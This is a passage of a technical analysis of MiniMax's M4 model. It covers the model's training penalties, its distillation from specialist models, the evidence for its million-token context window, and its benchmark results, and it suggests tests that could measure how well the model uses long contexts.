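M4's training penalized both reasoning tokens and the number of turns, because a model penalized only for reasoning tokens can learn to think briefly and try things out more often. Each attempt adds another turn, with another tool call and another result in the context, so an agent that writes less doesn't necessarily finish sooner. Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that MiniMax had already considered how long tools take when it trained M2.

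A fixed penalty works badly for very long tasks. If it reaches its maximum at 200 turns, for example, runs of 250 and 500 turns receive the same penalty, so training does not favour the shorter one. MiniMax instead compares each run with other attempts at the same task, so the 250-turn run is still favoured. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, the combined penalty reduced total output by about 20 per cent, 雷峰网 reports. The number of turns also fell clearly, each turn contained more work, and the results improved.

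A run with fewer turns also saves memory in a long-context model, because it collects fewer error messages and file listings. The context window fills more slowly, and the indexer has less irrelevant text to search.

### From 28 specialists to one model

MiniMax made 28 copies of the same starting model and trained each on its own kind of task, in parallel and partly on different types of chip. It then combined these specialized models into one general model, M4.

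It used distillation for this, in which a student model learns from one or more teachers. Here the student attempts a task itself, and the specialist for that field rates each token the student wrote, given everything before it. The signal is positive if the specialist assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. The specialist doesn't need to run the task again, which saves a lot of time when a task has hundreds of steps.

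MiniMax first trained the student on only the beginnings of long runs, then gradually moved on to longer stretches once it matched the specialists there. On three agent tests (DeepSWE, ProgramBench and AutomationBench), the student did about as well as the specialists or slightly better, and its training took roughly 40 per cent of the chip time needed to train on complete runs.

A likely reason is that mistakes build on each other. If an untrained student chooses the wrong approach at step 20, the remaining 300 steps start from a situation the specialist would never have reached, so the specialist's ratings of those steps teach the student little. Once the student has learned to begin well, the later steps are worth training on.

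This is the clearest available example of how MiniMax extended the length of M4's training material. But it concerns the length of tasks, and a task of several hundred steps may use only a small part of the context window. The upper limit in reinforcement learning was a million tokens, and what M4 learned about the far end of its window depends on how many runs reached it.

### Direct tests of long contexts

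RULER, which includes needle-retrieval and counting tasks, and MRCR, which tests repeated requests in one conversation, would directly measure how well M4 uses its context. M4 does not seem to have a publicly reported score on either test at any context length. MiniMax did report results at a million tokens for its two linear-attention models of 2025.

Artificial Analysis has not filled this gap. Its long-context reasoning test, AA-LCR, asks questions about sets of documents with about 100,000 tokens. But AA-LCR is not among the nine tests in its current index, none of which is specifically about long contexts. Even a good result on AA-LCR would cover only the first tenth of M4's window.

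Results at shorter lengths are a poor guide to results at longer ones. M1 lost 17 points on MRCR between 128,000 tokens and a million. M4 could lose more, because its indexer has nearly eight times as many blocks to choose from at a million tokens. It could also lose less, because it is a much larger model and was trained on long agent runs. At present, nobody outside MiniMax can say which will happen, or at what length M4 becomes unreliable.

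Outsiders don't have to wait for the weights to find out, because M4 is already available through an API. RULER has 13 tasks, and its developers used 500 examples of each at every length. At M4's price of $0.80 per million input tokens, the complete test at a million tokens would cost about

$$13\times500\times\$0.80=\$5{,}200$$

plus a small amount for the answers. A smaller test, with a hundred examples each of the two counting tasks and the task with chains of variables, would cost $240 and cover the likeliest weaknesses of block selection.

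### What a day-long task demands

MiniMax presented a much longer task when it launched M4. Starting from an empty folder, the model spent 24 hours building a web browser with a graphical interface. 凤凰网科技 reports that it made more than 4,000 tool calls and wrote about 120,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust. The browser needed components for reading web pages, arranging them on the screen, drawing graphics and running JavaScript. A fault in one component could stop later ones from working, so M4 had to test its code repeatedly, find the causes of errors and correct them.

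This is an impressive amount of work, about one tool call every 22 seconds, but it doesn't test a million-token memory. At roughly ten tokens per line, 120,000 lines come to 1.2 million tokens, more than the whole window. To fit all 4,000 tool calls into a million tokens, M4 could have used only 250 tokens for each, including its reasoning, its code and the result. The agent program almost certainly removed or summarized part of the history, or divided the work among several copies of M4.

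An agent program can save space in the context window by deleting old tool results, since the model can usually read a file again. It can have the model write a summary and continue from that, but the summary may leave out a detail that matters later. It can also keep a list of goals and decisions in a separate file.

Deleting old text also costs money. If the agent program deletes an early result from a history of 500,000 tokens, and 400,000 tokens come after it, the server can no longer use its prefix cache for those 400,000 and has to process them again. At M4's prices, that costs 32 cents instead of 2. A large window lets the program put off such deletions, so it is useful even for tasks that eventually outgrow it.

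Outside testers have tried shorter projects. 爱范儿 asked M4 to imitate a Mac desktop in a web page, with working notes, a music player and a terminal. It then asked for a web browser and a fix to the music player, which went silent when the user moved the progress bar. M4 traced the fault to the way the program reconnected its audio components, and fixed it without breaking the features that already worked. In the same review, after watching M4 build a stadium for a ticket website, 爱范儿 praised the model's ability to keep to its original goal over hundreds or even thousands of turns.

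The stadium is weak evidence for that ability. Its code is about 70,000 tokens long, or 7 per cent of the window. A second copy of M4 also advised the first, so the first did not have to keep track of all the information alone.

### Counting the tokens in an agent run

Reports of token use can make a run seem to need a larger context than it does. MiniMax says M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per task on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, which is more than M2.5 could have held at once. Totals like this probably count the history again each time the agent program sends it to the model.

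If every call adds $a$ tokens to the history, the total number of tokens after $n$ calls is

$$a+2a+\dots+na=a\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 700 tokens to its context, the context lengths over all the calls add up to 3.5 million tokens, although the context never exceeds 70,000. This total grows with the square of the number of calls, so 200 calls would bring it to 14 million, with only 140,000 tokens in the context.

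M4's figures from Artificial Analysis show the same pattern. Over the whole index, the model took in 13.9 billion tokens and wrote 143 million, or 97 input tokens for every output token. All that input would have cost about $11,100 at M4's list price if the server had processed it from scratch, and $695 at the rate for cached input. These totals don't show how long the individual contexts were.

### SWE-Marathon

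The most relevant available score for M4's work on long tasks comes from SWE-Marathon, a test of long software-engineering jobs. Park reports that M4 scored 44.0 and a proprietary model scored 73.3. The gap was much smaller on FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a programming test on which M4 scored 33.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 48.8.

It would be easy to conclude that M4 forgets too much over a long job. But a model can fall far behind on long tasks even if its memory is just as good. Suppose that a task has $n$ steps and that the model has the same small chance $e$ of a fatal mistake at each one. It then finishes the task with a probability of

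$$(1-e)^n$$

If a typical SWE-Marathon task had 1,000 steps and the scores were the percentages of tasks completed, M4 would make a fatal mistake at 0.08 per cent of its steps and its rival at 0.03 per cent. The same error rates would give very different gaps at other lengths:

| Steps in the task | M4 | Proprietary model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 97% | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 44% | 73% | 29 points |
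| 3,000 | 9% | 39% | 31 points |

Real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, so the calculation is only an illustration. It shows that a difference in error rate too small to notice in a short task can determine whether a long one succeeds, whatever causes the mistakes.

Those causes are hard to tell apart because they all lower the score equally. For example, a user might say at the start that the format of a database must stay the same, and the agent might change it 2,000 steps later. M4's indexer may have missed the block with the instruction. The agent program may have dropped the instruction from a summary. Or M4 may have read the instruction but failed to predict that its new code would change the format. The first is a failure of long-context attention, the second of the software around the model, and the third of programming skill.

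Differences in planning add to the uncertainty, because two models with equally good memories could get very different scores. A model that divides a program into sensible parts can work on one part without looking at the others, so it needs to remember less.

To isolate the value of the long window, one could run M4 twice on the same tasks with the same agent program, once with the full million tokens and once with a limit of 200,000. Equal scores would mean that the longer window contributes little to this kind of work. A clear drop at 200,000 would show that M4 uses the additional context, though it could still miss some of it.

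### The 30 benchmarks

M4 ranks first among open-weight models on 27 of the 30 benchmarks compared in the technical report, according to Park. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the other three. MiniMax classes M4 as an open-weight model, although it has not yet released the weights as promised. Proprietary models still lead on some of the benchmarks, including the two programming tests above.

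MiniMax compiled this comparison itself. Third parties ran some of the tests through the API, but Park notes that conditions sometimes differed between models. M3.1-Flash, another MiniMax model, graded two finance benchmarks. It may score M4's style of writing and reasoning more highly because MiniMax developed both models and may have trained them on similar data. Using a grader from another company, or having people mark a sample of answers, would show whether this affected the scores. Bias in the two finance tests cannot explain M4's lead on most of the other tests.

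The comparison supports the view that M4 is one of the best open-weight models overall, but it does not test the context window.

### Artificial Analysis's results

Artificial Analysis compares M4 with models in the same price range, which include many of the leading proprietary ones. M4's index score is above their median, but it also needed more tokens and more time than most of them:

| Measure | M4 | Median |
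|---|---|---|
| Index score | 47 | 43 |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 143 million | 71.1 million |
| Time per task | 16.9 minutes | 12.9 minutes |

Artificial Analysis places M4 41st of 99 models in its comparison. 橘AI puts it 12th on the same index, behind 11 closed models and tied with Kimi K3.1 Pro for first among open models. M4 may rank lower in the Artificial Analysis comparison because that list includes several versions or settings of the same model.

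M4 wrote twice as many tokens as the median model, even though its training penalized long runs. This is probably due in part to its default setting, which is the highest level of reasoning effort. M4 generated text quickly in these tests, at 146 tokens per second, so it is slow mainly because it writes so much. Its low price partly makes up for the extra tokens, and a task costs $1.74 on average.

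The time per task also gives a rough idea of how much of the window these tests can fill. At 146 tokens per second, M4 can write at most about 148,000 tokens in 16.9 minutes. Files and tool results also take up space, but an average task would need more than 800,000 tokens of them to fill the window.
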